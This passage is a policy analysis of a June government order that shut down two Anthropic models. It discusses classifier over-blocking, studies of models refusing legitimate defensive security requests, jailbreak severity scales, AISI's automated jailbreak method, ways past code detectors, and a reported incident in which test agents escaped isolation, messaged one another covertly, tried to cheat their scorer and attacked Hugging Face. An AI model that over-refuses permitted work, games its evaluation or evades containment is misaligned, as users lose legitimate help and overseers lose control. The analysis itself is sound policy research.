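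There are also good reasons to expect a small effect. Both models were three days old when Anthropic withdrew them, so few organisations could have reorganised their work around them. Fable 5 was also an unlikely tool for security work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that it passed cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 from its first day. For many such questions, a defender would therefore have got an answer from the same model before and after the order.

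Organisations with Mythos 5 probably lost more. Later figures give some idea of how much better Anthropic's best security model is than its next best. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, in which Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, found 81.3%. But Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its results over Mythos 5.1, and that the bugs left in Firefox were becoming fewer and harder to find. The newest model may therefore be only slightly better at finding ordinary flaws but much better at finding the most difficult ones. These figures come from Anthropic and a partner and are for models released in November, so they are only a loose guide to June.

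A proper study would compare how quickly Anthropic's partners and similar organisations without Mythos fixed flaws before, during and after the shutdown. The partners have the necessary records. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that people called "Black October". Those disclosures cannot show what effect the 18-day shutdown had, because they came almost four months after the models returned, during rapid progress in AI.

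### The safety margin and false positives

Defenders did not get back quite the same Fable 5 that they had lost, because Anthropic had made its safety classifiers stricter.

Anthropic sorts security requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful ones. Asking for help finding vulnerabilities is ambiguous, and asking for a chain of exploits is harmful. The classifiers block both kinds, as well as requests that are probably harmless but look a little like them. Anthropic calls this last group the "safety margin". It gives some protection against classifier mistakes and jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches only requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

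A margin like this can block many harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one security request in a thousand is dangerous, and a firm makes its classifier stricter. The share of dangerous requests it misses falls from 5% to 1%, but the share of harmless requests it blocks rises from 1% to 5%. Out of a million requests, the stricter classifier stops 40 more dangerous ones and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if a single dangerous answer could help an attacker shut down a hospital, but not if it would only give information that is easy to find elsewhere.

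Users complained about Fable 5 before the government intervened. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch story, quotes IBM security researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that the model refused even to read a security-related blog post. Another specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code was enough to move a user to the weaker model. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a disease researcher whose sessions switched to Opus 4.8 when he typed "hello", which looks more like a malfunction than a deliberate safety margin. The government's order can't have caused any of this, because Anthropic had chosen these settings itself.

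The order probably did cause the next increase, when Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had read Amazon's report, had warned during the shutdown that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". If that is right, the company satisfied the government partly by blocking more work that it considered harmless.

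After Fable 5 returned, some users found coding tasks more restricted and could not get answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic replied that some routine coding would temporarily go to Opus 4.8, and that it would try to separate misuse from legitimate requests more accurately in the following weeks.

Anthropic made the first large correction on 7 August, when it changed its biology safeguards. In its tests, the change reduced the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic said that the new model's safeguards were equally robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks had added little safety.

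Anthropic has not said how much the June classifier increased false positives, so these figures can't show whether security users are better or worse off than before the order. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report what they find. These specialists have to apply for access to Mythos instead.

This pattern fits the prediction that AI firms will over-comply more through filters than through shutdowns. Anthropic ended the shutdown as soon as the government let it, but did not greatly reduce its cybersecurity blocks until more than four months later. A blocked user still gets an answer from an older model, so each false positive does Anthropic very little harm.

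### How often models refuse defensive requests

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,390 real defensive requests that students made to AI models during the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 291 of them (12.2%).

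| Group of requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused most often on some of the tasks that matter most during an attack. But Campbell and colleagues defined refusal broadly, counting answers that suggested consulting a professional or gave only general advice, as well as plain refusals. They also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. The share of students who got no help at all was therefore probably lower than 12.2%.

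The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But they refused mostly for other reasons, even though Campbell and colleagues call such words the dominant predictor of refusal. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so only about 120 of the 2,390 requests can have contained these words, and those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. When the researchers trained software to predict refusals, it did much better using the general meaning of a request than using a list of suspicious words.

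The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. This could be because students mentioned permission when asking for something more sensitive. But when the researchers removed the claim of permission from those requests and tried again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. So the claim itself probably caused some of the refusals, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both suspicious words and a claim of permission, but the other percentages imply that this group contained only about ten requests.

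All three models date from 2024, and these refusals came from the models themselves, whereas Fable 5 also has separate classifiers. The 12.2% is therefore not an estimate for current products. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's launch classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions, because most of those sessions had nothing to do with security. Anthropic has not published the figure defenders would need, which is the share of legitimate security requests that a current model blocks.

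Linder and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in newer models, though they did not measure a refusal rate. Three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for exactly the same actions with a different introduction. Linder and colleagues recommend judging a request by its technical content, including how much it would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests. This would protect common defensive tasks, but they acknowledge that it would not stop an attacker from splitting an attack into small pieces.

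Refusals are likely to matter more as companies hand security work to AI agents. A student can rephrase a refused question, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent may just fail and leave a system exposed. This concern is reasonable, but they did not test agents.

### The case for withdrawing a model briefly

When a firm withdraws a model, attackers lose access to it too, and AI models can now do real damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that they try to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

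By December, two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and nobody deliberately planted a way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026)), and Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their defences.

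AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result is therefore closer to what an attacker could do after stealing a model or thoroughly defeating its safeguards, and does not show what an ordinary customer could do. American officials were worried about roughly that kind of attack with Fable 5 in June, and AISI's result makes their worry look more reasonable than the open letter did.

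A short pause may also do defenders little harm, since they can keep using older models. But more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in August that there was only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). If that window lasts six months, an 18-day pause would take up a tenth of it.

Whether a withdrawal improves security depends largely on what attackers can use instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 unknown flaws. Defenders find and fix 60 with the best model, but only 40 with an older one. Attackers find some of the 100 flaws at random and can exploit those that defenders have not fixed.

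| Situation | Flaws defenders fix | Flaws attackers find | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have the best model | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| Model withdrawn, attackers have only a poor substitute | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| Model withdrawn, attackers have a good substitute | 40 | 25 | 15 |

In this example, the withdrawal improves security only if it cuts the number of flaws attackers find by more than a third, from 30 to fewer than 20.

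Taking Fable 5 offline did not keep the ability that Amazon reported from attackers, because the weaker models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download. The shutdown could have kept other abilities from them only if someone was about to find a much deeper jailbreak. Officials may have feared this, but they have not shown that it was about to happen.

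Attackers had no equally good substitute for Mythos 5 in June. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in offensive cyber ability, and Barry later put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

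Keeping Mythos 5 from attackers between June and November could therefore have been very valuable, but Anthropic was already doing that by limiting the model to selected partners. The complete withdrawal added protection only against misuse by a partner, or by someone who had gained access through one. The government reportedly suspected such a case. If it was right, cutting off that one partner would have dealt with the problem with far less harm to the other partners.

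After November, a ban on Mythos 5 would have achieved even less, because attackers could run a comparable model on their own computers. Defenders could run it too, although some companies and government agencies may be unwilling to trust a Chinese model with their security work. Lee's Firefox test also suggests that many attackers don't need the best model. GLM 5.3 was months behind the leading closed models but could still build an attack from a published fix before users received the update.

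## Rules that lead firms to comply narrowly

Under the decision rule described earlier, a firm drops an item once the chance that it is unlawful passes a threshold, and heavier expected penalties lower that threshold. A lawmaker who wants narrower compliance can make clearer what the law covers, reduce the penalty for honest mistakes, penalize firms for cutting off lawful users, or give firms time and a workable way to tell users apart. Existing laws use all of these methods, but researchers have measured the effects of very few.

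### Orders that name their target

Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets out the minimum that an order to remove illegal content must contain. The authority must cite its legal basis, explain which provision the content breaks, and give the exact web address or other details that let the host find it. It must also explain how to appeal, and it must limit the order's territory to what is strictly necessary. If a post is illegal in Germany but lawful in Ireland, blocking it only in Germany will often be enough.

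Precision affects p, the chance that an item is unlawful. A host given an exact address knows what the order covers, so it has no reason to delete a whole discussion, as one Indian news site did in Dara's test. Under the Act, hosts publish the number of orders they receive and the median time they take to act. Those figures don't show whether a host also removed material that no order named, so Article 9's effect on over-compliance is still mostly theoretical.

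An order to remove content at one web address doesn't cover copies posted elsewhere. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insulting comment and others like it. The EU's Court of Justice allowed national judges to order the removal of equivalent posts, but only if the order is specific enough for the host to find them with automated tools, without making its own legal judgement. An order about an AI jailbreak could cover variants in the same way.

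### Warning before the first order

Hosts have one hour to obey a removal order under the EU's terrorist content regulation. An authority that has never sent a host an order must explain the procedure and deadlines to that host at least 12 hours in advance, except in "duly justified" emergencies. Twelve hours is too short to build a filter, but it gives a small host time to find out which overnight staff can delete a page.

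Two other clauses in the regulation probably matter more. One lets the host ask for clarification if an order contains obvious errors or too little information, and the hour starts only when the host gets an answer. The other delays the start of the hour if the host cannot comply for technical reasons that are not its fault. A firm is therefore not penalized for waiting while it does not know what to do or has no means of doing it.

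A clause of this kind might not have helped Anthropic on 12 June. The company could not identify foreign users, but it could switch the models off for everyone, so Commerce could have replied that compliance was possible. A version for AI orders would have to pause the deadline when a firm cannot comply without also cutting off people the order does not cover.

The European Commission counted at least 349 removal orders from six member states by the end of 2023, and hosts acted quickly on most of them. Hosts can evidently comply within one hour when an order includes the content's address. The emergency exception is a weakness, though, because firms are most likely to panic in an emergency, and the authority that wants to skip the warning also decides whether an emergency exists.

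### A cost for wrongful removal

The US copyright rule on false complaints, section 512(f), applies only to someone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing. It penalizes the person who complains, not the host, though lawyers often describe it as the penalty for wrongful takedowns. It therefore leaves w, the host's cost of removing a lawful item, at zero. At best, it discourages false complaints, so a host that obeys every complaint removes fewer lawful items.

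Stephanie Lenz's case shows why few people sue over wrongful takedowns. In 2007 she posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal Music had YouTube take it down. YouTube restored it about six weeks later, after she objected. Lenz sued, and a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But the court required only an honest belief that the use was unlawful, even an unreasonable one. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after the takedown. Few users will go through that to recover losses that are often close to nothing. WordPress's owner, Automattic, won about $25,000 in 2015, but its opponent never appeared in court.

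Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires large platforms to try to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Article 17(7) adds that these efforts must not block lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that a filter breaches this requirement if it cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

The directive sets no fine for a wrongful block, so w rises only if national law provides a remedy. Germany's 2021 law lets user associations sue platforms that repeatedly block lawful uses. The law also presumes that certain short excerpts are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of a film or 160 characters of text, provided the user combines them with other material and earns little from them. A platform must leave such an upload online while it considers a complaint. This presumption may do more good than the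 threat of lawsuits, because software can measure the length of a clip but cannot recognise a parody.

In the maze experiment, the threat of paying compensation hardly improved hosts' first answers. A duty to keep serving Americans would likewise have been little help to Anthropic on the night of 12 June, but two weeks later it might have led the company to start checking passports.

### Protection for honest mistakes

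The good-faith protection in US copyright law covers only hosts that remove material. To encourage narrow compliance, lawmakers would also have to protect firms that continue to serve users they believe in good faith are lawful.

Giving firms time to correct mistakes has a similar effect, because it reduces the penalty, D, to zero for errors they fix promptly. The California Consumer Privacy Act originally gave businesses 30 days to fix an alleged violation after the state notified them. In July 2021, a year after enforcement began, the attorney general reported that 75% of the notified businesses had done so in time and that the rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation.

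This suggests that many violations were mistakes or neglect that firms could easily fix. It does not show how many firms had waited for a notice before acting, and the main argument against cure periods is that they let firms wait. California ended the automatic right to a cure period in 2023.

A cure period would suit an AI filter that occasionally misses a forbidden request, and it would make an imperfect nationality check usable. It is much less suited to rare but catastrophic misuse, because fixing the filter the next day does not undo an attack on a hospital.

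### Other ways to comply

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The directive names the affected models and parts, describes the defect, and sets out what operators must do and by when. Under section 39.19 of the FAA's rules, anyone may propose a different method or deadline that provides an acceptable level of safety. Operators can usually also fly a grounded aircraft to a repair site.

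In the decision rule, an approved method gives the firm an option with no penalty, so the firm no longer has to choose between risking D and giving up everything the product earns.

Two emergency directives show how much depends on having a method for compliance ready. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded the 171 aircraft with the same type of panel, while 737-9s without it could keep flying. Operators had to inspect the panels using an FAA-approved method, but the agency did not settle on a final one until 24 January, so the aircraft stayed on the ground for about three weeks.

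In November 2025 the European regulator ordered airlines to fix a fault in a flight-control computer before the next normal flight. The fault affected about 6,000 Airbus jets. For most of them, the fix was to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Within three days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

Both orders were immediate and precise. The Airbus order was much less disruptive, probably because a fix already existed, although a loose panel may also be harder to repair than faulty software. Reverting to older software also resembles sending AI requests to an older model.

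Aviation is easier to regulate than AI in some ways. Regulators know who owns each aircraft and have worked with manufacturers for decades. People who write jailbreaks study AI safeguards and adapt to them, a problem that inspectors don't face with defective aircraft parts.

### Wind-down periods and general licences

When the US Treasury imposes sanctions on a large company, it often issues general licences, which permit a class of transactions without requiring each firm to apply. Some exempt a type of activity, such as selling medicine, and others give firms a period to finish existing business. During that period, D is zero for the permitted transactions.

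Firms don't always trust wind-down periods. On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian company Rusal, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, and gave its customers until 5 June to wind down existing contracts. Within two weeks the London Metal Exchange had restricted new deliveries of Rusal's metal, the shipping company Maersk had stopped accepting its cargo, and aluminium prices had jumped. The licence that allowed the wind-down mainly protected Americans, and firms didn't want to hold metal that might soon be impossible to sell. Prices fell sharply on 23 April, when the Treasury extended the period to October and said it might lift the sanctions if Rusal's owner gave up control.

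A wind-down period is poorly suited to a dangerous AI capability because attackers could keep using the capability for as long as everyone else. An exemption for a class of users would work much better. Commerce's list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June worked much like a general licence. If Commerce had attached that list to the original order, those organisations might never have lost access.

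### Prompt clarification

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The Treasury said North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, but it was unclear whether the ban covered its source code, which anyone could read and copy on GitHub.

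GitHub removed the code and suspended the accounts of several developers, who were not on the sanctions list. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, then posted copies of the code for teaching, with legal support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. GitHub left those copies up. It therefore seems to have worried mainly about providing a service to a sanctioned organisation, rather than about the code being illegal.

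On 13 September the Treasury explained that Americans could copy the code, publish it online, discuss it and teach it, as long as they did not carry out a forbidden transaction. About nine days later, GitHub restored the project's pages and the suspended accounts. The code came back read-only, which was close to targeted compliance because people could view and copy it but its developers could not use GitHub to change it.

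The Treasury also addressed the small sums that somebody had sent through Tornado Cash to the public wallets of celebrities, who could not refuse them. The lending service Aave had blocked some recipients from its website. The Treasury said that its rules technically applied to the recipients but that it would not prioritise enforcement against them for late reports.

The timing suggests that clarification works, by lowering p for the items it covers. It doesn't prove this, because GitHub was also under public pressure and Tornado Cash users had sued the Treasury five days before it published its answers. Still, the answers took five weeks, whereas the courts took more than two years to rule that the Treasury had no power to sanction the service's core self-running programs. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

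### Vetted access and identity checks

An AI firm can vet some of its customers before any order arrives. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders, had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Vetting lowers p for each of these accounts, because the firm knows who the customer is and can hold it to a contract. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also admits individuals who verify their identity.

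Anthropic shut out its vetted partners on 12 June along with everybody else. It had vetted them for trustworthiness, but the order's only criterion was nationality. A vetted list protects its members only if the authority agrees in advance to accept it.

Anthropic has since expanded its vetting. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a Cyber Verification Program that has offered three levels of access since October, with Glasswing members moving to the Specialized Access level. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 was available inside Claude Security, a product for security teams. A tool built for one job can give people some of a model's capabilities even if they would not qualify for full access.

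Vetting favours organisations with a legal department and a recognisable name. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the model more than a bank does, but she has less to show a reviewer. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists such maintainers among the groups it wants to prioritise. A good vetting system also makes it easier for a government to demand that a firm exclude everyone who has not passed it, as the GPT-5.6 preview showed.

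Firms could much more easily obey an order to restrict access by nationality if they had already checked every user's identity. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that American "know your customer" law, which requires banks to identify their clients, does not apply to AI companies. Even a perfect check at sign-up would not stop an American from passing a model's answers to a foreigner.

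Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider, risk-based know-your-customer checks. If that means checking only people who want the most dangerous capabilities, most users would never have to show a passport. But those checks would not help with an order like the one in June, which covered every use of the model.

The privacy risk is considerable. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. An AI firm would hold more sensitive data, because it could link a passport to everything the person had asked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched with mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that safety monitoring was now close to "potential government visibility".

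Firms can reduce these risks. A verification company could tell the AI firm only whether a user is a US citizen or permanent resident, and then delete the document. Monitoring also does not always require storing conversations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system for businesses that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention.

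### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, and they had no common way to measure it. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
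- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

In a fuller draft that followed within days, Anthropic adds up the four scores to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

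If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be CJS-0 too, since weaker models matched what Fable 5 had done. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale and ran the tests. Officials' main worry is what else the technique might expose. A score based on the outputs found so far reflects that worry only if the reviewers use their power to raise the score.

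*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of four criteria. Two resemble Anthropic's: how dangerous the exposed content is and how many people can obtain the technique. The other two are how many subjects the jailbreak works on and whether it keeps working through a long task by an AI agent. CNAS would have government bodies reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and then choose a proportionate response, ranging from patching the flaw to limiting access to verified users to cutting off the public.

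Independent scoring matters because developers have an interest in low scores. Gleave, who has tested models for several developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they listen to reports but dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

The scale for rating jailbreaks is still a proposal. The latest step came in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, put forward a system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for ordinary software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. No government is obliged to hold back because a company gives a jailbreak a low score.

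Governments can tie duties to a score, however. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency CISA used CVSS severity levels to set deadlines for federal agencies, giving them 15 days to fix critical flaws on their internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. In 2021 it added a separate list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, partly because high scores had not reliably predicted which flaws attackers would choose. A jailbreak scale may need a similar list of jailbreaks known to be in use. The scale would help firms mainly if the government promised to order a shutdown only above a stated level, which would make D more predictable.

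### The 12 June order redrafted

This table shows how Commerce could have written the order so that Anthropic could comply narrowly the same evening. It assumes that Commerce had the legal power to restrict use of the models at all.

| Point | Order of 12 June | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Any access to either model | Finding security flaws that widely available models cannot find, and writing code that exploits flaws; Amazon's report attached as an example |
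| Covered users | Every foreign person and every foreign destination | For Fable 5, the same, except staff of listed defenders; for Mythos 5, only partners named in a confidential annex |
| Accepted interim measure | None | For Fable 5, send all requests that involve program code to Claude Opus 4.8, except from listed defenders and verified Americans; for Mythos 5, suspend the named partners |
| Deadline | Immediate | Six hours |
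| Other methods | Apply for a licence | Anthropic may propose an equally safe method, and Commerce must answer within 48 hours |
| Mistakes | Criminal and civil penalties | No penalty for requests that slip past the accepted measure, if Anthropic closes each gap within 24 hours of learning of it |
| End | None | After 21 days, or once government testers find that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in 99% of attempts; renewal requires written reasons |

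The behaviour comes from the "high-risk dual use" category in Anthropic's draft of early July. Judging it request by request on a Friday night would be too hard, particularly because the existing classifier had just failed to catch Amazon's technique. The interim measure therefore uses a much cruder test. Software can recognise program code quite easily, and Anthropic could move all of Claude Code, its programming tool, to the older model.

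This would still over-comply, because American programmers would lose Fable 5 for coding until they verified their status, and a student with a harmless homework problem would get an answer from Opus 4.8. But a novelist in Ohio or a translator in Lyon would notice no change, and Mythos 5 would stay available to every partner that officials did not suspect. Opus 4.8 might run short of capacity, although the real shutdown also pushed Fable 5's users onto older models.

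Six hours is a guess, because only Anthropic's engineers know the system well. The company took more than four and a half hours to switch off both models that night, so six hours would leave little time for testing. The protection for mistakes makes up for this by letting Anthropic start with an imperfect measure and improve it over the weekend.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model would earn $100 million over the period of a shutdown, and that diverting all coding requests would cost the firm $60 million of it. Under the original order, only a complete shutdown was sure to avoid the penalty. Under the redraft, diversion also avoids it, so a firm that still switched everything off would give up another $40 million without any added protection from the penalty. Outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the shutdown was a protest.

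### What the redraft gives up

Officials would lose some secrecy, because the order would describe the technique that worried them and could become public. Bloomberg published the real letter within four days. A confidential annex helps, but more people would see it, and a suspended partner would soon work out that it was under suspicion. The loss would have been small for Amazon's technique, because Anthropic already had the report, but it would be much greater if the government had learned of a flaw from a spy.

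Drafting also takes time and knowledge. To write the interim measure, an official must know that Opus 4.8 can take over flagged requests and that the company keeps a list of vetted partners. Commerce officials were on the phone with Anthropic for more than four hours before the letter arrived, which may have been long enough to ask about both. If an attack were already under way, even one hour could be too long. Templates written in advance would help, as they presumably do at the FAA, which named the Boeing panel within a day of the accident.

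The redraft's most serious weakness is its coverage of unknown variants, because someone who has found one way past a safeguard may soon find others. CNAS describes an automated method that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026. The method finds jailbreaks by starting from distorted prompts and gradually removing the distortion. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to tasks performed by AI agents within days.

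Diverting all code covers many variants of Amazon's technique, since it doesn't depend on how the user words the request. But an attacker could get past the code detector by describing a program in ordinary prose. The redraft also wouldn't cover a jailbreak that exposed knowledge of biological weapons. If officials had good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were about to fail across many subjects, a full shutdown would have been the safer order, and it should have openly covered everyone.

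### Do precise rules invite evasion?

Firms can design products to stay just within a precise rule. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which nearly matched its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Commerce took a year to extend the restrictions to the A800.

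Lawmakers often respond by adding a broad ban on evasion, but that can bring the vagueness back. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some criminals split their cash into smaller deposits. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to do this to avoid the report. In 2017 a Treasury watchdog found that most of the seizures it sampled under this law took legally earned money.

The R Street Institute argues that arbitrary rules also invite gaming and selective compliance. It has a point, since a firm that cannot predict what an authority will punish has less reason to invest in obeying, and a vague order gives its lawyers more to argue about. But precise rules are not necessarily harder to evade, as clear export limits allowed Nvidia to sell the A800 chip legally.

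In June, Anthropic could have evaded a precise order by making a small change to Fable 5 and releasing it under a new name, so the redraft should also cover any later model built on the same weights. This addition is easy to write and would not make the order much vaguer. Jailbreakers are a different problem because they attack the firm's safeguards however the order is worded. Commerce would need to update the accepted measure as new jailbreaking techniques appeared, and the firm would have to report those techniques promptly. A firm is more likely to do that if an honest report does not expose it to prosecution.

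## Emergency powers over AI models

In June the Commerce Department used an export control law to restrict two AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want the government to have a power designed for AI, and they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. They call Commerce's use of export law awkward in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

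### The attack on Hugging Face

Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 then joined the attack.

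Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many of the agents were working on tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat the software that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

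Hundreds of agents cooperated on a break-in that nobody had asked for, so regulators have good reason to want a way to stop a model quickly. But a government order would probably have come too late. The attack began on 11 July and wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI did not say it was behind the attack until 21 July, according to the chronology in Willison (2026).

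Cutting off customers would not have helped either, because the agents were running inside OpenAI and one of the models was for internal use only. An alarm inside the company, a way to halt the test and a duty to warn Hugging Face immediately would have been more useful.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a shutdown that removed the danger would be worth up to $1 billion of disruption to the firm and its users. If the chance is only 0.01%, the shutdown is worth no more than $10 million.

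Officials will rarely know which figure is closer to the truth. If they consider both equally likely, the expected loss is $505 million, nearly all of it from the higher estimate. Uncertainty can therefore justify drastic action even when the danger turns out to be small.

Whether officials should wait for better evidence depends on how soon the harm could occur. Suppose a shutdown costs $500 million, and one day of testing would reveal whether the chance of harm is 1% or 0.01%. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 days, waiting a day adds at most $50 million in expected damage, and there is an even chance that the tests will show the shutdown is unnecessary. Testing first then costs $280 million on average, compared with $500 million for shutting down immediately. But if all the risk is tonight, testing first costs $505 million on average, so officials should shut down immediately.

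The best response also depends on what other controls exist. In this invented example, the chance of disaster is 1% if nobody acts. Some risk remains even after a full shutdown, because attackers may use another model.

| Response | Cost of disruption | Remaining chance of disaster | Total expected cost if the damage is $100 billion | Total expected cost if the damage is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
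| Nothing | $0 | 1% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Selective control | $50 million | 0.2% | $250 million | $2.05 billion |
| Full shutdown | $500 million | 0.1% | $600 million | $1.5 billion |

If the possible damage is $100 billion, the selective control is clearly best, but the shutdown is still much better than nothing if the firm has never built that control. If the possible damage is $1 trillion, the shutdown is best even when the selective control is ready, because the small extra reduction in risk is worth more than the extra disruption. A regulator who fears harm on that scale may reasonably want a firm to do more than a narrow order requires.

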